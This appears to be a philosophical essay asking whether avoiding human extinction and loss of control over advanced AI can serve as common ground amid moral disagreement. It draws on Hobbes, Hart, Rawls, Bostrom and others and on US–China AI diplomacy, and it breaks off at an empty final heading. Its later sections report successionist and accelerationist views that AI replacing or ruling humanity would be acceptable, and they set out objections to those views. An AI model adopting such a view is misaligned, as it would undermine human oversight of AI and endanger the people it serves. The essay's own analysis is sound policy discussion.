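# Avoiding Extinction and Loss of Control as Common Ground Amid Moral Disagreement

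## The argument for agreeing on survival before anything else

Governments, companies and political movements disagree about justice, religion, freedom and what makes a human life go well. They still have to decide what limits to put on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and to some extent they have to decide together, since a dangerous system built in one country could harm people everywhere. Supporters of one family of proposals argue for setting aside, for now, the question of what a good society is and starting from the claim that humanity should not die out or permanently lose control of the AI systems it builds. People who agree on almost nothing else could accept that claim, and policy and international law could begin there.

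Something like this is already happening between the United States and China. At the White House in September 2026, Chinese President Xi Jinping urged that AI stay "under human control" while President Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Officials from the two countries had just held a dialogue on AI, which *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts with Trump's public rejection of such guardrails. The presidents agreed on a channel for AI safety and, according to the White House, on saying "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

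They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". Just before the meeting, the US government had tightened limits on advanced AI chip exports to China. The day after the meeting, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, "even as the two countries compete for AI supremacy", in the words of AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). So the two sides are looking for something small to agree on while they remain rivals in AI, trade and ideology.

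### What the terms mean

Extinction, the simplest of the terms, means that no human beings are left and none will come after. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe. The goal is therefore to prevent early extinction.

Existential risk covers more than extinction. *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines it to include any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover, though he did not mean that either was acceptable. A Reich that lasted forever would presumably be an existential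 catastrophe, even with billions of people alive under it, because it would permanently curtail humanity's potential.

Someone then has to judge which permanent conditions waste humanity's potential. A later version of Bostrom's definition, which *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) uses as its working definition, explicitly mentions potential for "desirable future development". A Catholic bishop, a Chinese Communist Party official and a Silicon Valley libertarian will disagree about which developments are desirable. Both versions also refer to intelligent life from Earth rather than human beings, so machine descendants could count as survivors.

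The narrow definition, human extinction, looks like the safer start for an agreement among such people. But it omits a case that worries many people about AI, in which humans survive but no longer decide anything that matters. The proposal therefore also covers loss of control, which here means a situation in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Official definitions vary. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, Barnett and Scher (2025) explicitly mean humanity as a whole losing its ability to influence the future for the better. A company's failure to shut down one program would be serious, but it would not count as loss of control in this sense. Barnett and Scher think that loss of control would probably, but not certainly, end in extinction.

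The survival standard is the minimal test that humanity neither goes extinct nor permanently loses control of advanced AI. A red line is a stated limit on AI behaviour, use or development that nobody may cross, whatever the benefit. Red lines might help meet the survival standard, but people can share that goal and still reject every red line anyone has proposed. Barnett and Scher, who strongly support such rules, wrote in 2025 that there was no international consensus yet on any particular one.

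### The five steps

Supporters of starting from survival rarely set out the whole argument in order. Written out, it needs something like this:

1. Almost every set of values needs humans to survive and to keep control of advanced AI. Whoever wants a just society, or a devout one, or just a rich one, needs people to live in it and needs those people to be able to act on their aims.
2. The parties see this, and actually hold survival and control as a goal.
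3. Because they share the goal, they come to share a view of which risks to refuse.
4. They can write that view down as a rule that binds them and that others can check.
5. The rule leaves their other disputes open, and it does not block deeper cooperation later.

Each step could fail even if the ones before it hold. Step 1 is a claim about what values require, and it could be true of a government that has never considered the matter, in which case step 2 is false. Step 3, the move from the goal to the risks a government should refuse, can fail because governments may disagree about how large those risks are. Two governments may both dread extinction, but one may think the next generation of AI has a one in ten chance of causing it while the other thinks the chance is one in a million. Druzin and colleagues concede that there is no scientific consensus on the probability. They argue that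 states still have a legal duty to act, based on the right to life together with the precautionary principle, the rule in international law that a lack of full certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious and irreversible harm. If they are right, governments do not need to agree on a probability before they act, though they would still need to agree on how much to give up.

Barnett and Scher favour an international halt to frontier AI development, but they know that many people don't. So they separate the halt from a smaller request, which is to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would make a halt possible. Even if there is no consensus on halting, they write, it "should be uncontroversial" that humanity ought to be able to stop if it decides to. The Off Switch is a good example of a thin target, a goal that people with different values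 can share because it assumes little about what a good future is. Someone who thinks the danger is remote can support building the switch and vote against ever using it. Still, the proposal may not be uncontroversial, because a government that expects to win the race has a reason not to help build a switch that its rivals could reach.

### Where the argument comes from

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes based politics on the wish to stay alive, an idea he worked out during the English Civil War. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he starts by assuming that people are similar enough in strength and wit that nobody is safe from the rest, that most of them want very much to go on living, and that they disagree about religion, morals and even what they need. He argues that without a government, each person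 judges his own case, and the disagreements feed a war of all against all.

Hobbes looked for motives for peace that did not depend on settling who was right. In the chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, he listed the passions that incline people to peace: fear of death, desire for the things a comfortable life requires, and hope of getting them by work. Reason, he wrote, then suggests "convenient articles of peace, upon which men may be drawn to agreement". Great Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of Hobbes* describes this as politics organised around "morally neutral needs" instead of contentious principles. Supporters of the survival standard hope for something very close to this.

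The same chapter also gives reasons to doubt this argument. People who fear death and distrust their neighbours have a reason to strike first, so a shared fear can lead to war as easily as to peace. People also don't all fear death equally. Hobbes thought that needy and hardy men, and those ambitious for military command, were inclined to keep a war going. His remedy was a common power strong enough to hold everyone to the articles of peace, but he saw no such power over sovereigns. He compared kings to gladiators, with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. He found this bearable because their rivalry protected their subjects' work and so did not bring the misery of a war between individuals. That reason no longer holds if the rivalry could kill all the subjects. Hobbes therefore gives good support for steps 1 and 2 but, for relations between states, very little help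 with step 4.

Three centuries later, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a more modest version of the argument in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Older theories of natural law rested on a full account of the human good, which included cultivating the intellect for Aristotle and knowing God for Aquinas. People dispute both of these aims, and Hart kept only survival. He treated the wish to survive as a plain fact about most people that could have been otherwise. He argued that anyone who asks how human beings should live together already assumes that they mean to live, since the question is not about the arrangements of a "suicide club".

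Hart then used the aim of survival and five "truisms" about people to derive rules that any workable society must have. Human bodies are easy to injure, so there must be limits on violence. No one is strong enough to dominate the others for long (even the strongest must sleep), so mutual restraint benefits everyone. People are selfish enough to need rules but considerate enough to follow them. Food and shelter are scarce, which calls for some form of property, and once people divide up the work they need binding promises. Finally, understanding and willpower are limited, so there must be sanctions to keep those who follow the rules from losing out to those who cheat. Hart called the result the minimum content of natural law.

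Anyone who wants to derive red lines from the goal of survival has to follow this pattern of combining an aim with facts to get rules. Hart could use facts that everyone accepts, but the parties dispute the corresponding facts about AI, such as how likely a system is to escape control or how easily a government could hide its development.

Hart himself noted two limits to his argument. The first is that it depends on rough equality, which states have never had. He wrote that for centuries this inequality made organised sanctions between states impossible and confined international law to matters that did not touch "vital" issues. Whether atomic weapons would make states more equal remained to be seen. An AI system far more capable than people, or a state with sole command of one, would likewise have little to gain from restraint. The second limit is that a society can survive while protecting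 only some of its members, as slave-owning societies did, so a group's survival does not settle who within it is safe.

Hobbes and Hart were writing about people who want to avoid their own deaths. Nuclear weapons extended the argument to the survival of the species. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* traces the idea of a joint statement by scientists to "Man's Peril", a BBC talk the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave in December 1954. The idea led to *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), whose eleven signatories included Albert Einstein. They wrote as "members of the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt", and promised to try to say no word that would appeal to one group more than another. They named the struggle between Communism and anti-Communism as the greatest conflict of the day and asked readers to set it aside. They also saw that people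 fear less for the species than for themselves. They complained that "mankind" feels vague and abstract, and that people hardly grasp that the danger is to them and their grandchildren.

The manifesto is a better test of the argument than its famous lines suggest, because the signatories also said what survival would require. They did not think a ban on hydrogen bombs would hold once a war began, so they concluded that mankind must renounce war itself and accept "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". None of the eleven added a footnote to the claim that nobody can desire the disappearance of the species, but some added footnotes to what they thought followed from it. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Communist, wanted war renounced "as a means of settling differences between States", which does not rule out revolutions or civil wars. He also wanted any limits on sovereignty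 to have the agreement of all parties and be in the interests of all. The American geneticist Hermann Muller would accept a reduction of armaments only if it was balanced and covered all of them.

AI campaigners now make the same argument. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the Global Call for AI Red Lines argued that nations which cannot agree on what to do with AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do" (quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025).

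### Shared words and hidden choices

Critics of the argument have two main complaints, which are in tension with each other. One is that the consensus is illusory because people agree on words but not on commitments. The talks between Trump and Xi give this some support. In September the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence"; in November, by BigGo Finance's account, they discussed it with strong interest but did not go into a definition. A week after Bessent described the two sides' understanding on military AI, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. A human is "involved" whether an officer spends an hour weighing each target or an hour approving a machine's list of two hundred. If this objection is right, the argument fails at step 2 or step 3. It is hard to say how much a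 few weeks of summit diplomacy can prove, since a vague phrase may be either an early draft of a commitment or a substitute for one.

The other complaint is that the agreement, though real, hides substantive choices. Suppose one government gained sole command of advanced AI and used it to rule everyone else indefinitely. Humans would still exist and be in control, so the survival standard would be met, but most people alive might think the future lost. Barnett and Scher count such permanent authoritarian rule as a catastrophe separate from loss of control. They rate their own preferred path, the Off Switch followed by a halt, as having a low risk of loss of control and a medium risk of a bad lock-in. Given those ratings, somebody who fears tyranny more than runaway machines could reasonably want a different policy. So putting survival first already ranks the dangers, and that ranking is one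 of the things the parties disagree about. This complaint challenges the claim in step 1 that survival and control serve almost everyone, and the claim in step 5 that the rule leaves other disputes alone.

A supporter can try to answer the complaint about empty words by specifying which systems, whose control and what level of risk the text means, and who inspects. Each detail gives the parties a more definite commitment but also something to object to, as Joliot-Curie and Muller did.

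## Why survival and human control might serve every set of values

Step 1 of the argument is that almost every set of values requires humans to survive and to keep control of advanced AI. Debating definitions and inspectors is worthwhile only if this is true. Supporters can model the claim on the American philosopher John Rawls's view that some things are worth having whatever a person wants out of life.

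### Survival as an all-purpose good

Rawls wanted to know which principles of justice people would agree on if nobody could rig them in his own favour. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology, but none of them knows his own class, talents, religion or aims. It is hard to see how they can choose what is best for them without knowing what they want.

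Rawls answered that they can still ask for primary goods, the all-purpose means that help with almost any plan of life. The list in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* covers basic rights and freedoms, access to offices and careers, money and property, and what Rawls called the "social bases of self-respect", the institutions that let people feel respected and feel that their aims are worth pursuing. Freedom of conscience and a secure livelihood, for example, help both a monk and a merchant, even though they want very different lives.

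Survival is not on the list, but it is easy to see why someone would add it, since people must be alive to benefit from liberties or income. The encyclopedia article, referring to Hobbes, mentions that almost anyone needs personal security and the absence of social chaos to live a good life.

Still, Rawls's reasoning does not fully apply to humanity's survival. He admitted that some people might not want more primary goods, "for religious or other reasons", but thought this did no harm because nobody would force them to accept more. Unlike an ascetic who turns down a salary, a person who thinks humanity should end cannot refuse its survival only for himself, so he has a grievance that the ascetic lacks.

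The argument for survival also has a gap concerning later generations. People who want to go on living have a reason to prevent a disaster that would kill them, but so far they have no reason to mind if humanity ends a century after their deaths. Rawls faced a similar problem. The people behind his veil of ignorance know that they are all alive at once, so they could still agree to save nothing for later generations. He therefore also required them to choose principles they would wish all earlier generations to have followed, and the argument for survival needs some similar addition.

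Governments negotiating over AI know who they are, unlike the parties behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Rawls thought that if people had full information and still had to be unanimous, they could settle "only a few rather obvious cases". Supporters of the survival standard are counting on survival being one of those cases.

### Reasons to care whether humanity continues

The simplest argument, given in step 1, is that every human project needs humans. Extinction would therefore rule out everything good that humans could do, but this leaves open whether the good is likely enough to make survival worth having. Survival is just as much a precondition of the things people fear, such as tyranny, so someone who expects a tyrant to win will not find much comfort in the fact that a free society would need people too.

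Bostrom gave a different reason in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He argued that humanity may be badly confused about what is valuable, and that if so, there is great option value (the value of keeping a choice open) in preserving its ability to find out and steer accordingly. Extinction, unlike a bad law, cannot be reversed. This reasoning supports a rule of thumb that Bostrom called "maxipok". *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a critical essay published by the research organisation Forethought, states the rule as saying that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

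The option value argument seems well suited to people who disagree about morals, since it requires only that they have some doubt about their own views. It is less persuasive to people who have no doubt. For example, a believer who is certain what God wants does not think humanity needs more time to find out, although he may want more time to persuade everyone else.

An option also has value only if somebody will be able and willing to use it. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a dictator over a permanently stable world regime who might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments in case they changed his mind. Humanity would survive, but in practice it would lose its ability to find out what is good and act on it. The survival standard mentions only extinction and loss of control to AI, so somebody who accepts it because of option value should also want to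 prevent permanent tyranny.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to widen the appeal further. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview about his book of that name, he gives five separate grounds for protecting humanity's future:

- **The present.** In almost any realistic scenario, a catastrophe would cut short the lives of everyone alive at the time.
- **The future.** Humanity could last for millions of years or far longer, with lives much better than today's. This is the ground that moves Ord most.
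- **The past.** Following Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century conservative, Ord treats civilisation as a partnership between generations. Without what earlier people handed down, even a crude iron shovel would be out of reach. A generation that let it all end would be the first of about 10,000 to fail to pass the inheritance on.
- **Character.** Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who is strong enough to get into serious trouble and who risks a whole life for the sake of the next few hours.
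- **Cosmic significance.** Earth may be the only place in the universe with intelligent life.

Ord says nobody has to accept all five, because any one of them gives a reason to care. He was reacting against an older argument that multiplied a tiny chance of extinction by about 10<sup>30</sup> future people, which he says always felt "a bit like a trick". A conservative who finds that sort of arithmetic repellent may readily agree with Burke. If people supported survival on such different moral grounds, they would have what Rawls called an overlapping consensus.

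The five grounds support the same conclusion, but not equally strongly. *Ethics of existential risk*, an overview on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Someone who cares only about people now alive will find nearly all of the loss in the step from peace to 99%. Parfit thought that killing the last 1% made by far the greater difference, because it would end everything that might have come afterwards. Both would support reducing the risk of extinction, but they might spend a budget very differently. The overview therefore distinguishes approving of risk reduction from giving it priority.

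Ord also accepts that humanity could end without harming anyone alive, for instance if everybody "painlessly" disappeared at the end of a natural life. In that case, concern for the present seems to give no reason to object.

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, argued in his 2012 Berkeley lectures, *The Afterlife*, that the living would still lose a great deal. By "afterlife" he meant other people living on after one's own death. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* relays the philosopher Niko Kolodny's summary of Scheffler's two thought experiments. In the doomsday scenario, a person dies in the normal way and everyone else dies thirty days later. In the infertility scenario, which Scheffler took from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, people live out their lives but no more babies are born.

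Scheffler thought that such news would make much of what people do seem pointless. That is fairly clear for cancer research, which may take generations to succeed. But he expected the effect to reach much further, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife* quotes his forecast of widespread "apathy, anomie, and despair". A teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare adds that people in James's novel lose interest even in food, sex and nature. According to the Notre Dame review, it follows that confidence in other people's survival does more to make things matter to us than any belief in a personal life after death. If Scheffler is right, this fills the gap that Rawls had to close with an extra requirement, because even people who feel no duty to future generations depend on their existence.

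The argument depends on a prediction of how people would feel, and the evidence for that prediction is a novel and the reader's own reaction. Some philosophers reply that friendship, play and comfort would still be valuable and might be enough to fill a life. I think the more awkward question for the survival standard is who the later people have to be.

According to the MIT handout, Scheffler also appeals to traditions, which let people see themselves as custodians of values for the future. A custodian of Orthodox Judaism or Marxism needs later generations to carry that tradition on. A world whose people had forgotten the tradition would be better than an empty one, since someone might revive it, but it would not give the custodian most of what she hoped for.

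In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas treated humanity's survival as a duty. He told people to act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. He thought a person may gamble with their own life but not with the existence of humanity. Jonas conceded that someone could, without contradiction, prefer a brilliant present to humanity having any future. He therefore based the duty on a metaphysical claim about the worth of there being humans in the world, which means that anyone who rejects the claim can also reject the duty. Because human life must be "genuine", the duty also requires more than survival. People could live on in a condition that Jonas would not have considered properly human, and Buddhists, transhumanists and Catholics would each describe that condition differently.

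### Agreeing on a direction

Parties can sometimes avoid comparing whole futures by asking only which way policy should move. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical object that assigns an arrow to every point in a space. Here each point is a political and moral position, and its arrow shows how someone with that position should change policy if machines far more capable than humans are coming.

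Bostrom and colleagues use economic equality as an example. Suppose a party now gives equality some amount of emphasis, *X*. Superintelligent AI would bring special circumstances, *Y*, such as a much larger share of income going to the owners of capital. The party should then give equality a new emphasis, *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*). A socialist and a libertarian start from very different values of *X* and may end at different values too, but if *f* increases the emphasis for both, they agree on the direction. The method is useful only if *f* has some such pattern. If every ideology needed its own separate answer, they write, *f* would be no more than a "lookup table". They also exclude patterns that nobody would welcome as a general policy. For example, two rivals might each have more reason than usual to attack the other, but neither wants a policy of more attacks by everyone.

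For AI risk they find a fairly clear arrow towards safety. They think it plausible that the chance of destruction, including extinction, would not be very small once superintelligence arrived, so parties of many kinds should put more effort into safety, and into avoiding a careless race, than they would for an ordinary technology. They also find an arrow towards speed, because superintelligence might lead to medicine that stops ageing, and people who care a lot about their own survival may want it early enough to save them. The paper's list of desirable policies therefore includes both "AI safety" and "expeditious progress", but the method does not specify how to trade one off against the other. Two governments could both follow the arrows and still disagree about whether to delay the next system by a year.

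### When a view favours survival

More effort on survival is a shared direction only among people whose views meet a certain condition. Let *p* be the probability that humanity survives, *S* the value that somebody expects the surviving future to have, by that person's own standards, and *E* the value of extinction by the same standards. The prospect as a whole is then worth

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*E*.

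If a policy raises *p* by *d* and changes nothing else, the prospect improves by *d*(*S* − *E*), which is positive only when *S* is greater than *E*. So a person has reason to favour a higher chance of survival only if they expect the surviving future to be better than extinction. Ord accepts something like this about his own reasons, saying that he would not be very concerned about existential risk if the future were inevitably heading for something dreary with hardly any value.

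Suppose, using invented numbers, that if humanity survives in control of AI, there is a 60% chance of shared rule, in which many peoples have a say, and a 40% chance that one power permanently rules everyone else. Each future gets a score under three value systems, with extinction at zero. The first system is based on prosperity, the second on self-government for one's own people, and the third mostly on preventing severe suffering, as in negative utilitarianism. Suppose also that a policy would raise the chance of survival from 80% to 90%.

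| Value system | Shared rule | One ruler | Expected value of survival | Effect of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperity | 100 | 60 | 84 | +8.4 |
| Self-rule | 100 | 10 | 64 | +6.4 |
| Preventing suffering | 10 | −40 | −10 | −1.0 |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because the rows have no common unit, so an 84 in one row isn't more than a 64 in another. People who hold either of the first two value systems should support the policy, though they want different worlds. People who hold the third should oppose it, because for them a 40% chance of a cruel regime outweighs the modest good they see in the alternative.

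People with the values in the third row fail the condition partly because of how likely they think it is that the world will have one ruler. If they came to think the chance was below 20%, their expected value would turn positive and they would join the others. They might therefore cooperate on a plan that began by making tyranny less likely. People with ordinary values can also fail the condition if they are pessimistic enough about who will run the world.

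Real policies also tend to change what kind of future survives. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of forming a strong world government to stop terrorists from using bioweapons. This would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian rule and make the future 5% less valuable. If surviving without the world government is worth 100, the expected value of the future is 99 without it and 95 with it. Following maxipok strictly would mean choosing the world government, even though its expected value is lower.

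The groups in the first two rows of the table can be divided in the same way. Suppose the policy still raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%, but does so by concentrating power, which raises the chance of one ruler from 40% to 60%. For people who care about prosperity, the whole prospect improves slightly, from 67.2 to 68.4. For people who care about self-rule, it drops from 51.2 to 41.4. Both groups still prefer survival to extinction, but they now have good reason to vote differently on the policy.

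### Who holds the control

If humanity avoids extinction, nobody can keep the benefit to themselves. Everyone also shares the danger. Bostrom and colleagues note that even a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the risk from superintelligence. But particular people hold control, and they can exclude others from it. In the extreme case that Bostrom and colleagues describe, one nation, organisation or individual would own and control everything. Humans would be in charge of AI in that world, but the girl would have no more say than before.

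Adding a future of AI control to the illustration can show what difference this makes. In that future, people stay alive but machines decide everything important. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to the way humans conserve giant pandas. Two groups that both care about self-rule would score AI control at 10, the same as living under one foreign ruler, because their own people don't govern themselves in either case.

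One group lives in a powerful country and expects the 60% chance of shared rule. Its members value human control at 64 and AI control at 10, so they should be willing to give up a lot to keep humans in charge. The other group expects foreigners to rule it whatever happens, so its members value human control and AI control equally, at 10. They still prefer survival to extinction, but a treaty that promises human control offers them nothing extra, and they have no reason to forgo useful AI for it.

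A supporter can reply that human rule leaves the excluded group a chance to contest it later. Human rulers grow old, fall out with their allies and need soldiers who will obey. AI systems that had permanently taken over might have none of these weaknesses. If the group has a one in five chance of winning self-rule back from a human ruler, human control is worth 28 to it, compared with 10 for AI control. This gives the group a reason to prefer human control, although the powerful country still has much more at stake.

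The strength of the reply depends on whether the ruler can still be removed, and advanced AI could change that too. Bostrom and colleagues note that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of the public or even of wider elites. Hart's argument relied on the strongest man having to sleep, but machine guards could protect a ruler while he slept. If the one in five chance shrinks to almost nothing, the excluded group would again be comparing 10 with 10.

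The danger of extinction gives the supporter a better argument. Barnett and Scher think loss of control would probably kill everyone eventually, in which case a score of 10 for AI control is too high. If half of such futures ended in extinction, the score would fall to 5, and human control would be the better option even for people who expect no share in it. But they would then want human control to stay alive, and would have no particular reason to help its present holders keep it.

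The excluded group would prefer an agreement to spread power out. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that many people might accept one while it is still unclear who will build superintelligence first. Most people, they write, would rather be sure of power over their own life than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. Like insurance, such an agreement appeals most to people who think they might need it, so a government that is confident of winning the race has to be persuaded that it could lose.

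## Views that do not put human survival or human control first

In the invented example, the people who cared mostly about preventing suffering opposed a policy that made survival more likely, but they would have supported it if a cruel regime had been less likely. Other people would oppose it however unlikely such a regime was. Some think humanity ought to die out, some would give the Earth to AI, and some believe the end of the world is for God to decide. How much trouble they cause for the agreement depends partly on whether they reject survival and control as goals or just rank other things higher. Someone who thinks extinction is desirable can still support a ban on killing people or replacing them without their consent. These people also differ in influence, since some are building advanced AI and others could hardly delay a treaty.

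### Dying out and having died out

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from Being Extinct, the state in which no humans exist any more. This is like the difference between dying and being dead. Someone can dread a painful death without minding that they won't exist afterwards. Torres, a philosopher, thinks nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad at least to the extent that people suffered or died early against their will. People disagree about what else, if anything, would make it bad.

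Equivalence views hold that extinction is only as bad as the process of dying out. On this view, if everyone freely chose to have no children, the species would disappear and nothing bad would have happened. The philosopher Jan Narveson reached this position from a form of utilitarianism that counts only effects on particular people, and concluded that nobody has a duty to keep humanity going.

People who hold a further-loss view think Being Extinct is a separate harm, because it rules out future generations or leaves science and art unfinished. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though not necessarily good.

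Torres imagines a catastrophe that gets worse with every death. When the last person dies, the badness stops rising on an equivalence view, rises sharply on a further-loss view, and falls on a pro-extinctionist view. A superintelligence could end humanity in several ways, and the three camps judge them differently.

| What the superintelligence does | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Most pro-extinctionist views |
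|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone with drones or engineered pathogens | Extremely bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Worse still, because the future is lost too | Terrible while it happens, better once it is over |
| Kills everyone instantly, without pain or warning | Bad if death harms a person who feels nothing | Very bad, because the future is lost | Wrong to do, though the result is an improvement |
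| Persuades everyone, by good arguments, to have no children | Not bad | A colossal tragedy | Very good |

All three camps condemn a violent end to humanity, which is also what most people have in mind when they call for rules on AI. They disagree about a peaceful one. The survival standard as worded forbids both. Their shared position is therefore closer to a ban on killing people than to the goal of human survival.

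The overlap does not extend to loss of control. Someone who objects to extinction only because of the deaths and suffering it would cause needs a further reason to object to a world in which AI makes every decision and people live long, comfortable lives.

Machine descendants could count as survivors under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, and Torres warns that even the word "human" is sometimes defined to include them. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, for example, use it to cover any descendants with moral status at least comparable to ours, even non-biological ones. Two people can therefore agree that "human extinction should be avoided" while one tries to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other works to replace it.

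### Choosing to die out

The philosopher David Benatar argued in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence always harms a person. A life contains pain, which is bad, and pleasure, which is good. He argues that if the person never exists, the absence of pain is good, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody is there to miss it. He concludes that never existing is better, even for somebody who would have been very happy, because it has no drawback and existing does. Critics reply that nobody is there to enjoy the absence of pain either, and that the argument fails if the two absences are treated alike.

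Antinatalism rejects the goal of human survival outright, and no improvement in humanity's prospects would change that. But as Torres explains, Benatar distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second, in which people die out by having no children. He even allows that some extra births might be justified to ease the decline if the last generations would otherwise be miserable enough. He could sign a treaty against AI systems that kill people, because it would not require anyone to have a child.

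Members of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement also want people to stop having children, for the sake of other species. Their motto is "May we live long and die out", and they too rule out any method that causes suffering or cuts lives short. Their case depends much more than Benatar's on how humans behave, and it would be much weaker if people stopped destroying habitats.

The Gaia Liberation Front is an exception. It calls humanity a "cancer" on the biosphere and urges a lone activist or small group to kill everyone with engineered pathogens. Its supporters would refuse even the ban on killing. Torres stresses that they don't represent pro-extinctionists in general, and they take no part in any negotiation. But one supporter with a laboratory and enough skill might cause the extinction that the agreement was supposed to prevent, and governments can only treat that person as they treat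 anyone else who plans a murder.

Negative utilitarians hold that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. For many of them, happiness still counts, so whether they favour human survival depends on how they expect the future to go. Strict negative utilitarians hold that only suffering counts. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that this view would give a ruler who could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly a duty to do so. Strict negative utilitarians can reply that a botched attempt would cause enormous suffering, and that even talking about such plans would make it harder to reduce suffering in other ways. These are good reasons to support a ban on killing, but they depend on consequences, so they could stop applying if a method looked certain to work.

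Torres cites Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who thinks an empty world would be the best possible one, though he wouldn't call it good. Knutsson has pointed out elsewhere that ordinary utilitarians face a similar problem, since they would seem to have a duty to kill everyone if that made room for enough happier beings.

As far as anyone can tell, no government or AI company bases its policy on the views of antinatalists or strict negative utilitarians. But some people in the AI industry do support the idea of making room for better beings.

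### Replacing humanity with AI

Successionists think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. The AI researcher Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession instead of resisting it.

In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take humanity's place. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that directly shape US AI policy. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it, and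 asked whether people should step aside if AI could carry it much further. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because the human spirit would live on in systems trained on human writing.

Successionists argue that experience and moral value are what ultimately matter, whatever kind of body has them, and that people should not stand in AI's way because it could have far more of both than humans do. But nobody yet has an accepted test for whether an AI system experiences anything. If AI replaced humans and felt nothing, the result would be a disaster by the successionists' own standard. A careful successionist therefore has a strong reason to keep humans in control until somebody settles the question, and could support a red line today while expecting to repeal it later.

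The conclusion also doesn't follow from the other two claims. The Vox writer objects that value is always value *to* someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. A successionist could reject that theory of value and still accept that eight billion people have a claim not to be killed. Similarly, a doctor may not kill a patient to free the bed for someone who would enjoy life more.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) classes the successionist Faggella's position with those explicitly opposed to human torment and destruction, but notes that it still leaves room for digital species to replace humanity. He might therefore accept a ban on killing. A ban on replacement without consent would be much harder for any successionist to accept. Most people would refuse, and a majority that agreed could not consent for the rest, so in practice the ban would rule out replacement for as long as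 it lasted. A successionist who joined an agreement would want the word "permanently" removed from the clause about control.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". People can support e/acc without accepting this, since wanting faster growth or less regulation is compatible with wanting humans to survive. Those who do accept it reject the survival of the species as a goal, and supporters who only want speed may still join them in voting against a treaty.

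Some people want *Homo sapiens* to give way to something else but aren't successionists. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that much of Silicon Valley hopes for posthumans who are transformed versions of existing people, perhaps with their minds uploaded to computers. When an interviewer asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, he hesitated at length before saying yes. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) reports that he immediately added that he wanted people to become radically different, immortal creatures. Someone with this hope who defines "human" broadly could sign a statement against extinction in good faith. The bishop from the first section might sign the same statement and be horrified by the future that person wants.

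### Keeping people alive but not in charge

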